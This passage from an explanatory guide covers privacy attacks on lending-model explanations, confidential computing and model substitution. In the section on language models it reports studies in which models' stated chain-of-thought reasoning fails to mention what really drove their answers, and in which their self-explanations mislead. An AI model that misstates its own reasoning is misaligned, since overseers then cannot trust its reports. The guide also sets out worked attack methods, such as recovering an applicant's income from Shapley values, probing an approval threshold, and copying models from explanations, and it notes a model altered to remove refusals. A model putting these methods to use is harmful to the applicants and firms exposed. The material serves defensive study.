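| Contribution of each input | Income −12 points, missed payments −10, years in current job +4, and so on for all 20 inputs | Her inputs, to someone who knows the model; the model itself, to someone who collects enough reports |
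| Counterfactual explanation | We would have approved this loan with an income of €38,000 | A point just past the boundary between rejection and approval |
| Reason codes | Income too low for this loan; recent missed payment | Which inputs counted most against her |

To find a counterfactual, a program searches for the application most similar to Marta's that the model would approve. The lender chooses reason codes from a fixed list, usually by calculating every input's contribution, but sends her only the codes for the few inputs that hurt her most.

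### Working out an income from a Shapley value

A popular way to calculate the contributions is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players, which here are the inputs. A program starts with an average applicant, replaces the values with Marta's one at a time and records how the score changes. The order can matter, since a missed payment may count for more when income is low, so her Shapley value for income is the average change in score when income is replaced, taken over all possible orders. Twenty inputs have about 2.4 quintillion orders, so tools such as SHAP estimate the average.

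In a linear model, each input adds a fixed number of points per unit, and the order makes no difference. If the inputs are also independent of each other, the Shapley value is simply:

value = w × (x − mean)

Here w is the input's weight and x is Marta's value. If the weight is 0.002 points per euro and the mean income is €40,000, her −12 points give her away:

−12 = 0.002 × (x − 40,000)

x = 40,000 − 12 / 0.002 = 34,000

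An attacker can find the weight and the mean without inside information by applying twice. Suppose he sees +20 with an income of €50,000 and +10 with €45,000. The difference of 10 points for €5,000 gives a weight of 0.002 points per euro, so +20 means his first income is €10,000 above the mean. If every input differs between his two applications, the same two reports reveal the weights and means of all 20 inputs.

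Many scoring models aren't linear, but an attacker can still learn from examples how to infer a person's data from an explanation. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, tested this on explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They sent in their own data, received Shapley values, and trained a small neural network to predict the data from the values. With 100 queries and data resembling the customers', the network reconstructed the inputs behind other people's Shapley values with an average deviation of 10%. Without such data, an attacker could recover only some of the inputs (at least 30%), with an average deviation of 14%. Raising the number of queries to 1,600 improved the results only slightly.

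The inputs that matter most to a decision were the easiest to recover, because they affect the Shapley values most. On a credit dataset, the average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.064 for the most influential input and 0.281 for one that hardly mattered. Models made of many decision trees, a common choice for credit scoring, were harder to attack than neural networks.

This attack works only if someone gets hold of Marta's report. Luo and colleagues note that a company may send its reports to an outside service for analysis, and customers may share theirs on social media. A report that lists only Shapley values looks harmless because it doesn't state her income. Removing a sensitive input from the model doesn't solve the problem. Duddu and Boutet found that explanations could reveal a person's race or sex even when the model had never received that information, because other inputs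 were correlated with it.

### Copying the model

A fraudster with a copy of the scoring model could test applications in private until one passes. The explanation that would most help him copy the model is a gradient, which lists how much a slight increase in each input would change the score. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so a single explanation reveals all of them.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) measured how much gradients help someone copy more complicated models in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*. They trained copies of a small network that recognises handwritten digits, some on its answers alone and some on its gradients too. A copy needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only a label. Each gradient contains a number for every one of the image's 784 pixels, while a label is just one of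 ten digits. Smoothing the gradients by averaging them over slightly altered images made practically no difference. For two larger image networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold.

Developers use gradients to find faults in a model, but applicants have no use for them. The lender should check that any interface it offers to brokers doesn't return gradients.

Counterfactuals pose more of a dilemma because they show where the decision changes, which helps both applicants and attackers. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) trained copies of models on records paired with their counterfactuals. On US census data, where the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, the copy agreed with the original in about 93% of cases after 1,000 queries. The attacker knew only how common each value of each input was.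 With no knowledge of the population, agreement fell to about 85%, still better than the 81% that a conventional attack achieved with more than 8,000 queries and realistic data.

The copies reached 98% agreement on data about Taiwanese credit-card customers. That doesn't necessarily make them better copies, because agreement is easy to reach when a model gives most people the same answer. The conventional attack reached 88.5% on the same data. Returning several different counterfactuals for each application made the copies more accurate.

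Later attacks can copy some models exactly. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies, describes one that rebuilds decision trees and random forests (models made of many trees) from the closest possible counterfactuals. An applicant's data is comparatively hard to reconstruct when the model is tree-based, but counterfactuals can reveal the model completely.

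### Why no type of explanation is always unsafe

Counterfactuals can also support membership inference. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from its training records, so a long distance between a record and its counterfactual suggests that the record was in the training data. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk et al., 2022) tests this idea with three methods of generating counterfactuals.

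The results ranged from worrying to negligible. On home-equity loan data, the attack identified 5.13% of members with the method that leaked most, at a false-positive rate of 1%. If half the people on the attacker's list were members, about 84% of the people it flagged would be members. With the other two methods, it identified 3.72% and 1.35%. On census and hospital data, it identified between 0.95% and 1.59%, while guessing would have found 1%. With the method that leaked most, the attack worked only when reversed, because members were closer to their counterfactuals than other people were.

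Oksuz and colleagues found the same unevenness across their 25 studies. Thirteen covered copying the model, nine covered membership and four covered reconstructing inputs, with one study in two groups. They conclude that "no explanation family is uniformly unsafe" and decline to rank the types. Gradients that made one attack much easier on simple images helped less on harder ones after processing. Explanations based on single pixels were useless for an attack that worked well on tables of data. A lender therefore can't judge the risk from a label such as "SHAP" or "counterfactual".

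Some of the reported risk exists even without explanations. In a membership attack on image models, the attackers used explanations to choose which parts of a picture to alter, then watched how the model's confidence changed. A version without explanations also did much better than older attacks. The lender needs to know how much an explanation adds to what the same attacker could learn from decisions alone. It can measure this by running each attack on its own model twice, once with explanations and once without, using the same number of queries each time.

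### Five ways to obtain an explanation

Oksuz and colleagues sort the attacks by how the attacker gets the explanation. The right-hand column shows how the lender could respond to each:

| Route | At the lender | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| The system returns it | A fraudster applies and reads his own reasons | Less detailed reasons, identity checks, query limits |
| The attacker works it out | He varies his application and watches the decision | Hiding exact scores, query limits |
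| Someone else's report leaks | A thief copies Marta's report from a mailbox or an old log | Encryption, access control, deletion |
| An insider has privileged access | An engineer can see how strongly each past loan influenced the model | Least privilege, a log of who used the tools |
| The firm publishes a general explanation | The website offers a simple model that imitates the real one | Privacy tests before publication |

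Switching off the explanation service stops attackers from using its explanations, but they can still learn about the model from its decisions. Suppose the lender returns only "approved" or "rejected". A fraudster who wants to know the minimum income for a certain loan can start with a range of €0 to €100,000, apply with €50,000, and keep halving the range according to the answer. After ten applications he knows the minimum to within €100. If the lender also shows him his exact score, he can use two applications that differ only in income, by €1,000, to estimate how much income affects the score near those values. Attackers can also train a copy of the model on the decisions and generate explanations from it.

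Reports the lender has already sent, and anything it has published, also remain in circulation. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Naretto and colleagues found that simplified models built to imitate the original sometimes revealed more about who was in the training data than the original did.

Switching explanations off would mainly hurt honest applicants. Marta wouldn't know whether to correct an error in her file, ask for a smaller loan or give up. A patient fraudster would have to submit more applications but could still learn a lot about the model.

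### Matching defences to threats

Each of the following measures protects against some of these threats and makes the explanation less useful or convenient in its own way:

| Measure | What it mainly hinders | Cost to the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Reason codes instead of numbers | Reconstructing her inputs, copying the model | She doesn't learn how much has to change |
| One stable, rounded counterfactual | Copying the model | She sees only one route to approval |
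| Identity checks and query limits | Collecting explanations in bulk | She can't explore many options, or do so anonymously |
| Noise | Some membership attacks | She may get the wrong reason |
| Handling reports as personal data | Reconstruction from leaked reports | She has to log in, and sharing takes more effort |

Reason codes reveal much less than rounded Shapley values. Four codes from a list of 20 can form 4,845 combinations, while 20 Shapley values rounded to five levels each can form 95 trillion. Nearly every applicant's set of rounded values would still be unique, and in Luo and colleagues' tests, rounding to as few as five levels barely hindered the attacker who had similar data. Sending only the most influential values reduced the number of inputs he could recover, but he recovered those about as accurately as before. With codes, Marta learns that her income counted against her,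 but not whether she needs to earn €1,000 more or €20,000 more.

A counterfactual tells a rejected loan applicant what income would get her approved. To reveal less about the model, the lender can return one counterfactual per application and repeat it whenever she asks. It should round the figure in the direction that keeps it true. If the model would approve the loan from €37,412, then "€38,000" is correct and hides the exact threshold, while "€37,000" would lead to a second rejection. The drawback of rounding up is that she may wait until she earns €588 more than she needs.

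A single target may also be useless to the applicant, for example if she can't earn more but would accept a smaller loan. The lender could let her choose whether to see a target for income or for loan size. It also has to plan for retraining, which may change the model's decision boundary. The fairest solution is to put an expiry date on the target and honour it until that date, provided nothing else in her application has changed.

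**Identity checks and query limits** make explanations harder to collect. Provision 5.2.2-2 of ETSI's standard requires developers that offer outside customers an interface to apply controls against attacks through it. It gives rate limits as an example but no figure. In Aïvodji and colleagues' tests, copies reached roughly 90% agreement after 250 queries. If the lender explains three applications per person per month, an attacker would need 84 identities to make that many queries in a month. This is a serious obstacle if the lender checks identity documents, but not if anyone with a new e-mail address can apply.

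Brokers need separate limits because they may legitimately submit thousands of applications. Looking for suspicious patterns is less promising. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that their attacker can prepare all the queries in advance, send only a few and spread them over several accounts, so they look like ordinary use. Limits also don't help once a report has leaked.

Adding noise to explanations is a poor fit for lending decisions. Suppose the lender adds a random error with a standard deviation of five points to every Shapley value. Marta's −12 would then reveal her income only to within about €2,500. But her income took 12 points off her score and her missed payments took off 10, and errors of that size would reverse their order about 39% of the time. She might spend a year repairing her payment record when her income was the bigger problem. The lender would also have to store and reuse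 the noisy values, because with fresh noise each time, an attacker could submit the same application 100 times and average the answers, cutting the error from five points to half a point.

In tests, altering explanations worked better against membership attacks than against copying the model. Oksuz and colleagues cite a test in which trimming, masking and adding noise to explanations reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. In a test of copying, a small perturbation of the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by no more than 0.65 percentage points. Disguising a model's confidence scores is not enough if the explanations are left untouched. Membership attacks against such a defence still scored about 0.87 to 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

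Differential privacy in training limits what explanations can reveal about past borrowers, but it does not protect Marta, who is a new applicant. To hide her inputs, the lender would have to make her explanation nearly indistinguishable from everyone else's, so it would no longer explain her decision. Private training may also shift the model's decision boundary, so that rejected applicants have to change more to be approved. *Explanations Leak* (2026) describes a three-way conflict between resistance to privacy attacks, model accuracy and explanation quality.

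**Handling reports as personal data** is the only measure in the table that deals directly with leaked reports. The lender should encrypt the full sets of Shapley values in its logs, along with the applicant's inputs, and erase both together. Replacing an applicant's name with a code number is not enough, because the values may reveal her income, which may help identify her. If an outside firm checks the model for bias, totals for groups of applicants are often enough. Marta should get her explanation through her account rather than by ordinary e-mail, with a copy she can download for a debt adviser.

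Up to four reason codes and one rounded target would serve most applicants well. The lender's reviewers can use the full Shapley values, because they need to check that the codes match what the model did.

### Whether a language model gives its real reasons

Shapley values come from running the scoring model repeatedly and measuring what changes. But when an employee asks the assistant why it recommended a supplier, the explanation is just more text from the language model. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call either kind of text faithful if it reflects what drove the answer.

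A common test of whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in only 39% of the cases where the hint had influenced its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a more favourable test, which found DeepSeek-R1 and two other reasoning models substantially more faithful than their counterparts without reasoning training. That test used only hints that encourage a model to agree with someone. Faithfulness also depends on the task and on how the reasoning is structured, so no single percentage describes a model in all settings.

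A model's stated reasoning can be unfaithful even when nobody has planted a hint in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that gave the same answer to logically contradictory questions and justified it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that a model's stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the task, as in a long calculation. On easier questions, a model may settle on an answer early and then produce more reasoning that doesn't affect the answer.

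Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a test closer to what a business needs. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000, and to explain each one. Other models then predicted what the first model would say about a similar person, with and without the explanation. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

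gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The models' actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that an observer lacks.

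But 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predicting models got the next case wrong after reading them. Given a choice between killing four men and killing four women, GPT-5.2 let its vehicle continue into the men and explained that it would take no active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. In the income test, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation than when they differed in sex or race. Mayne and colleagues therefore think explanations mislead mostly because models struggle to describe how they weigh relevant facts, not because they hide prejudice.

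Researchers disagree about whether bigger models explain themselves better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to name a change to the input that would alter their own answer, then tested whether it did. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with size in two families of open models, but they found no clear trend among commercial ones. They suggest that size stops mattering much once a model is moderately capable.

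Newer models do not reliably reason more faithfully. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, suggested less faithful reasoning than an earlier model's in some situations. Anthropic's tests consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. None of the leading developers publishes results for a full set of faithfulness tests, and their methods differ too much for customers to compare the results.

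A language model should never choose the reasons for a loan rejection. It can turn the lender's reason codes into a readable letter, if a program checks that the letter contains those reasons and no others. The lender can directly test explanations from the payslip reader, which passes an income figure to the scoring model. If an explanation cites the figure labelled "net pay", an engineer can change that figure and see whether the payslip reader's output changes.

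### Why providers hide the reasoning

Customers of the leading commercial models usually see only a summary of the chain of thought, or just the answer. The main reason is distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's output. Written-out reasoning is especially good training material because it shows the steps as well as the result. Davies and Bearman add that reasoning sometimes includes dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer.

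Copying can also be a safety problem, because distilled models often lose the safety training of the original, as *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) points out. But the paper also notes that visible reasoning helps users understand an answer and trust it more. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) objects that hiding the reasoning deprives users of valuable information.

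As a compromise, both papers propose that the provider alter the reasoning so that people can still follow it but a model trained on it learns less. One method puts each intermediate conclusion before the steps that lead to it. The altered reasoning is less useful to an auditor because it is no longer an exact record of what the model wrote. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that even summaries can still contain enough information to train a capable copy.

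Davies and Bearman recommend giving a model's full reasoning only to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and government evaluators. METR, one of the organisations that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, has already received raw reasoning from developers under agreed terms. A lender is unlikely to get the raw reasoning of its supplier's model.

Without the full text of the model's reasoning, the lender loses a possible warning sign, such as a mention of an instruction hidden in a supplier's PDF. The text is much less useful as evidence of why the model gave an answer, because it might not contain the real reason. The assistant should instead show employees the passages it retrieved, with links to the documents. The links don't prove that the model relied on those passages, but an employee can open the contract and check whether the answer is right.

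## Using models on machines the business does not control

The supplier that withholds its model's reasoning also runs the model on its own machines, so the lender can't see who reads its requests or whether the answer came from the model it pays for.

### Four arrangements

The lender could use the supplier's ordinary interface on standard terms, or sign a contract under which the supplier stores nothing (zero data retention). It could also rent machines with confidential computing, chip features that stop even the cloud company from reading data in use. Or it could run a downloaded model on its own hardware, as it already does with the payslip reader.

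| Arrangement | Who can read the data | Who can change the model | What the lender can check | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | The supplier and its subcontractors; intruders; courts, from stored copies | The supplier | The answers | Storage, staff access, model version |
| No-retention contract | The supplier, its subcontractors and intruders, while the model processes a request | The supplier | The answers and the contract's wording | That nobody keeps a copy |
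| Confidential computing | The protected software; anyone who exploits a flaw in it or tampers with the hardware | The supplier, though software changed before launch fails the lender's check | Which software started, and sometimes which model file | The chip maker, the building's security, the absence of serious flaws |
| Own hardware | The lender's administrators; intruders | The lender's release team | Model file, settings and logs | The model's training, the hardware |

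The lender can check the most when it runs a model on its own hardware, but it can run only models whose files it can obtain, which excludes most of the leading commercial ones. Confidential computing has a similar gap in available models for now, though *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing a confidential computing service.

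The lender can use more than one arrangement. A program could send questions about personnel files to a model on the lender's own servers, and questions about holiday rules to a commercial model under a no-retention contract.

### What a no-retention contract leaves open

OpenRouter passes customers' requests on to many companies that run models. According to OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention*, a promise not to train on customers' data is weaker than zero retention, because some providers that don't train on requests still keep them for legal reasons or to scan for abuse. OpenRouter's zero-retention setting doesn't cover added tools such as web search.

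Dragos sent providers prompts containing fake secrets and found that requests had been stolen at three of them, including some marked for zero retention. Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that the test also showed that no-retention settings had been ignored. Each prompt contained a unique web address and a fake key to Amazon's cloud, so anyone who tried a key revealed which prompt had leaked. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language article from the news site anoni.net, reports that at one provider, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during several short periods, and somebody tried some of the keys within hours. All three providers learned of the breaches from Dragos.

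A no-retention contract limits what a thief can find in storage, but an intruder inside the system can copy requests as they arrive. The promise can also fail without a break-in. According to the same article, the AI company MiniMax admitted that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from forwarded requests, including some marked for zero retention, logged them, and automatically visited some of them. Apart from those visits, MiniMax found no sign that outsiders had seen prompts or answers. It deleted the logged addresses.

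OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and removed the no-retention label from 125 endpoints (a provider's access points for particular models), some of them as a precaution. It now wants validation before restoring the label, and is adapting Dragos's method to run its own checks.

The lender can also plant a few fake keys in its own requests and treat any use of one as an incident. Even if nobody uses them, a thief may have read the requests without trying every key. The lender should also contract directly with the company that runs the model, because every firm that forwards a request can read all of it.

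### How confidential computing works

Encryption normally protects data on a disk and on the network, but a processor has to decrypt the data to work on it. On an ordinary cloud server, anyone who controls the machine can then read prompts, answers and model weights in memory. Confidential computing closes this gap in several steps, which Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe for Intel processors and NVIDIA's AI chips:

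1. The processor sets aside an isolated area of memory, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts it with a key that the cloud company's software never receives. The AI chip starts in a matching protected mode, and the connection between the two is encrypted.
2. As the software loads, the processor computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of what it loaded.
3. The processor signs the measurement with a key that the customer can trace back to the chip maker. This signed evidence is an attestation. The AI chip produces one too.
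4. The customer checks the signatures and compares the measurement with a published value.
5. If they match, the customer releases the key to its data.

The attestation also has to be fresh and tied to the right machine. In simplified form, it is:

attestation = Sign(measurement, n, p)

Here n is a random number that the lender has just chosen, so nobody can reuse an earlier attestation, and p is a public key created inside the protected area. The lender encrypts its data key with p, so only the software in that area can decrypt it.

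The last step matters most when servers start and stop all day and need the same stored data. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that a key broker in an ordinary cloud relies on the cluster's management software to identify a program. Whoever controls that software could therefore obtain the key. If the lender runs its own broker and requires an attestation, controlling the cluster is no longer enough to obtain the key.

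### Why the software has to be open to inspection

A measurement shows only that the loaded software matches a particular hash. A program that sent a copy of every prompt to its developer would still have a valid measurement. The check protects the lender's data only if someone the lender trusts has read the source code and can build it and get the same hash. Publishing the source code therefore strengthens security here. The supplier can still keep customers' data secret, and can also keep the weights secret if it loads them separately.

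Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, the servers behind some of its devices' AI features, around this idea. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Apple promised to publish the software image of every production version and list it in an append-only public log. Users' devices send data only to servers that can attest to running listed software. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* adds that the system must have no privileged interface through which staff could bypass the protections, even during a serious outage, and that no one may widen staff access on a running server, for instance by loading more software.

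Businesses can buy similar protection. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes a service from the Canadian AI company Cohere that is meant to hide customers' data from both Cohere and the cloud provider. In September, Cohere planned to publish the code that serves its models, so that auditors could confirm that it doesn't log or export data. Until the code is public, an attestation can confirm that it hasn't changed, but customers have to trust Cohere about what the code does.

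NEAR AI, which runs open models in protected environments, publishes its code, dependencies and configurations. In November, its *Security Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that an intruder had exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that served its models. The intruder could have observed requests on one server, including confidential ones. The hardware had worked as designed, but the vulnerable program was inside the protected environment.

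Outsiders had nearly found the problem. Miller reports that teemoon, the maker of an Android app for NEAR AI, had been reviewing every published image since July. In August it noted that SGLang's control functions did not require a password, and in September that only NEAR AI's own proxy protected them from outside requests. But it missed the bug in the proxy and the function that could run an attacker's code. The same public files could have shown an attacker that no password was required. Publication helps defenders only if someone reviews the files and the supplier acts on what they find.

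Few people review these services professionally. Miller knows of one professional audit, from 2025, of the software underlying several of them, and of no reward programme that covers them. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's, missed a flaw at the reseller Venice. Its server rewrote the key used to encrypt each answer, so an insider there could have substituted another key and read the answers.

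Phala, another provider of protected inference, had a more basic failure. According to Miller, its breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. The lender's own program should therefore verify the attestation before it sends anything, and stop if the check fails. This check makes updates harder. When NEAR AI fixed SGLang, a customer enforcing it would have had to approve a new measurement quickly or stop using the service.

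### Physical access and TEE.fail

Confidential computing protects much better against remote intruders and curious administrators than against someone who can open the server. Researchers demonstrated this in October 2025 with an attack called TEE.fail, in which the attacker places a device between the processor and its memory and analyses the traffic (SecurityWeek). The attack worked on fully updated machines with Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that cost under $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025).

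The researchers extracted encryption keys and, in some cases, the keys that sign attestations. Losing a signing key is more serious, because a thief can use it to sign a false attestation for an unprotected machine. That machine would pass the lender's check, and the lender would hand over its data key. The researchers showed that the stolen keys also undermined the protection of NVIDIA's AI chips.

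AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device on the memory bus, because its technology is not meant to prevent physical attacks. SC Media reports that Intel doesn't plan any either. No later fix appears to exist. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes another attack, published in September, that combines control of the server with a similar device to feed old encrypted data back to the processor.

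A lender that rents protected machines should ask who can enter the data centre and who audits that access. An established cloud company with guarded buildings is a better choice than an unknown operator offering the same chips. Good design can also limit the damage from tampering. Apple requires that attackers be unable to target particular users, so someone who tampers with one server shouldn't be able to choose whose requests it receives.

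### What the protection costs

Confidential computing barely slows the AI chip's calculations. The cost comes from encrypting data that moves between the processor and the AI chip, or between several AI chips. It depends heavily on the software and the type of request, as these measurements show:

| Study | NVIDIA chip | Loss of output speed |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | B200 | About 1–3% |
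| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | B200 | 30–40% |
| Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | H100 | 15.0% and 17.5%, for two models |

Wang and colleagues, who work at Mozilla's Anonym, divide by the slower speed, so they report their gaps as 17.7% and 21.1%. Those larger figures are the extra capacity a firm would need to make up the loss. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity on similar machines, then testing with real requests.

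Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, and they measured speed without testing whether the protection holds. Their most useful result for the lender is that the loss of speed was smaller for longer answers. With inputs of 1,024 tokens on eight chips, the loss was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048. The staff assistant reads several passages and usually writes a short reply, so the lender should plan for the higher figure, which takes about 17% more capacity to make up (1 / 0.856 ≈ 1.17).

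### Finding out which model answered

A supplier can save money by answering some requests with a smaller or older model while charging for the advertised one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution and requires an audit to catch substitutions, avoid accusing honest suppliers, and keep working when a supplier tries to evade it.

Intruders can also swap models. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026) reports that an intruder replaced one of its models for about 53 hours with a copy altered to remove refusals. The copy did as well as the original on two tests of ability, but it refused one of 100 harmful requests, whereas the original had refused 98.

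A customer who checked only the quality of answers would have missed this, so the lender's routine tests should include requests that the model ought to refuse. Five such requests a day would be enough to notice such a large change. If each refusal is independent, the original would refuse at least four of the five on 99.6% of days, and the copy would refuse none on 95% of days. But the intruder replaced only one deployment behind the service, so some test requests could have reached an unaltered one.

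### Statistical tests

Partial substitution is harder to notice. *API-TAIL* (2026), published in October, uses only the text of the answers. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. One such measure is:

surprise = −log P(answer | request) / number of tokens

Suppose each answer gets a score based on its probability under the advertised model, and genuine answers average 1.0 while a substitute's average 1.5. If the supplier swaps 10% of 200 answers, the overall average rises only to 1.05, and a legitimate change to the supplier's settings could raise it just as much. The settings change would shift all 200 scores together, whereas the substitution leaves about 20 that are unusual individually. *API-TAIL* looks for those outliers. Its evaluation covered 26 honest endpoints, six substitute models and 143,955 responses.

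The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model to calculate the probabilities, so the method suits open models. For closed models, *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to identify the model from the summaries of its reasoning that customers receive. It also warns that audits based only on output or style are often easy to defeat with realistic substitution strategies. The lender can use such tests to decide when to question a supplier, but a suspicious result alone is weak grounds for accusing the supplier of fraud.

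### Recomputing answers and proving them

With an open model, the lender can also rerun a random sample of requests on a trusted machine. Chips round numbers slightly differently, and one changed token can alter the rest of an answer, so it should compare the probabilities of the tokens instead of demanding identical text. If the supplier swaps a share s of answers and each recomputation reliably exposes a swap, the chance of catching at least one in k checks is:

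1 − (1 − s)^k

For s = 10%, 44 checks give a 99% chance of detecting a swap. For s = 1%, the lender needs 459 checks for the same chance. At 40,000 requests a day, 459 checks add about 1.1% to the computing work, although the lender still needs a machine that can run the model. The lender should choose the sample after the answers arrive, so that the supplier can't give those requests special treatment. This method is practical now for open models, but it reveals a swap only afterwards.

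A cryptographic proof of inference would remove the need for a second machine. The supplier commits to a fixed set of weights, then sends each answer with a proof that those weights produced it. The customer can verify the proof without seeing the weights. Creating the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer, so this isn't practical for an assistant that serves 2,000 people. It is more realistic for a small scoring model. The lender could prove to an outsider that the model it committed to produced Marta's score, though showing a regulator the model in confidence is simpler.

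Attestation is the most practical check for large models if the measurement includes a hash of the weights. A swapped file would then change the measurement or fail to load. But the processor takes the measurement at launch, so it doesn't reveal a model replaced while the program is running. The intruder at NEAR AI ran code through a function for updating weights. Before relying on attestation to identify a model, the lender should confirm that the published software has no such function, or that nobody can reach it from outside.

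## Deciding what to tell customers, auditors and the public

NEAR AI's published files helped a volunteer notice a weak point in its servers, and they could have helped an intruder just as much. A business faces a similar trade-off when it decides how much to say about its defences.

### Two views of secrecy

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A leaked key is easy to replace, but staff, suppliers and former employees know the design, and changing it may take months. An open design also gets more reviewers. Digital signatures, differential privacy and the broker's rule about registered suppliers follow Kerckhoffs's principle, because an attacker gains little by reading about them.

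The opposing view is that many machine-learning defences have no key to protect. A filter for hostile text only makes attacks harder. Keeping its details secret forces an attacker to experiment on the live system, where someone may notice. People who hold this view don't usually claim that secrecy is enough. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, accept that security shouldn't rest on obscurity alone but write that obscurity "often proves helpful".

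The two sides mainly disagree about how much less effective a weak defence becomes when attackers know about it. Fenaux and colleagues measured this in one case.

### A game between attacker and defender

They studied attacks on image classifiers, in which someone alters a picture so slightly that people see no difference but the model names the wrong object. The attacker has no access to the target model, so he prepares the picture on his own model, called a surrogate, and submits it to the target once. Either model can be ordinary or "defended", meaning built to withstand such alterations.

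The researchers ran nine attacks across 181 models and two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On average, attacks worked better when the surrogate matched the target, so it helps an attacker to know whether the target is defended. For an attack called VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the target misclassified these percentages of images:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
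| Undefended surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If a defender always uses a defended model and says so, attackers will use a defended surrogate, and the model will misclassify 36.41% of images. Using and announcing an undefended model would raise that to 58.16%.

The defender can do slightly better by choosing a model at random for each image and hiding the choice. If it uses an undefended model for a share q of images, the attacker can expect:

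with an undefended surrogate: 58.16q + 30.01(1 − q)

with a defended surrogate: 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

The attacker will pick whichever is larger, so the defender's best q makes them equal. That gives 23.32q = 6.40(1 − q), or q ≈ 0.215, and both lines come to 36.07. Revealing a fixed choice therefore leaves the defender 0.34 percentage points worse off.

Disclosure led to a loss in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image dataset, and the loss was never more than 1.04 points. In a more realistic version, where the attacker could pick the best of the nine attacks, the loss was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.

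### Publishing the odds but not the draw

The defender loses by revealing the choice it actually made. Suppose it instead announces that it uses an undefended model for 21.5% of images, without saying which ones. The attacker still gets 36.07% with either surrogate, so the announcement doesn't help. This is an example of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player who mixes choices in the best proportions loses nothing if the opponent learns those proportions. Fenaux and colleagues didn't compare this option, because their transparent defender could only commit to one fixed choice.

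An attacker who learned the draw for every image could match it each time, which would raise the error rate to about 41.1%. The draw works like a key, so the result fits Kerckhoffs's principle better than it first appears.

The measured harm from disclosure also depends on whether errors on unattacked pictures are counted. Without an attack, the undefended models misclassified 24.22% of ImageNet pictures and the defended ones 28.34%. After subtracting those errors, the defended model is the better choice against the VNI-FGSM attack whether or not the attacker knows about it, so disclosure does no harm. The same subtraction removes the harm in seven of the 11 cases. In those seven, hiding the choice helped only because it let the defender sometimes use the undefended model, which is more accurate on ordinary pictures.

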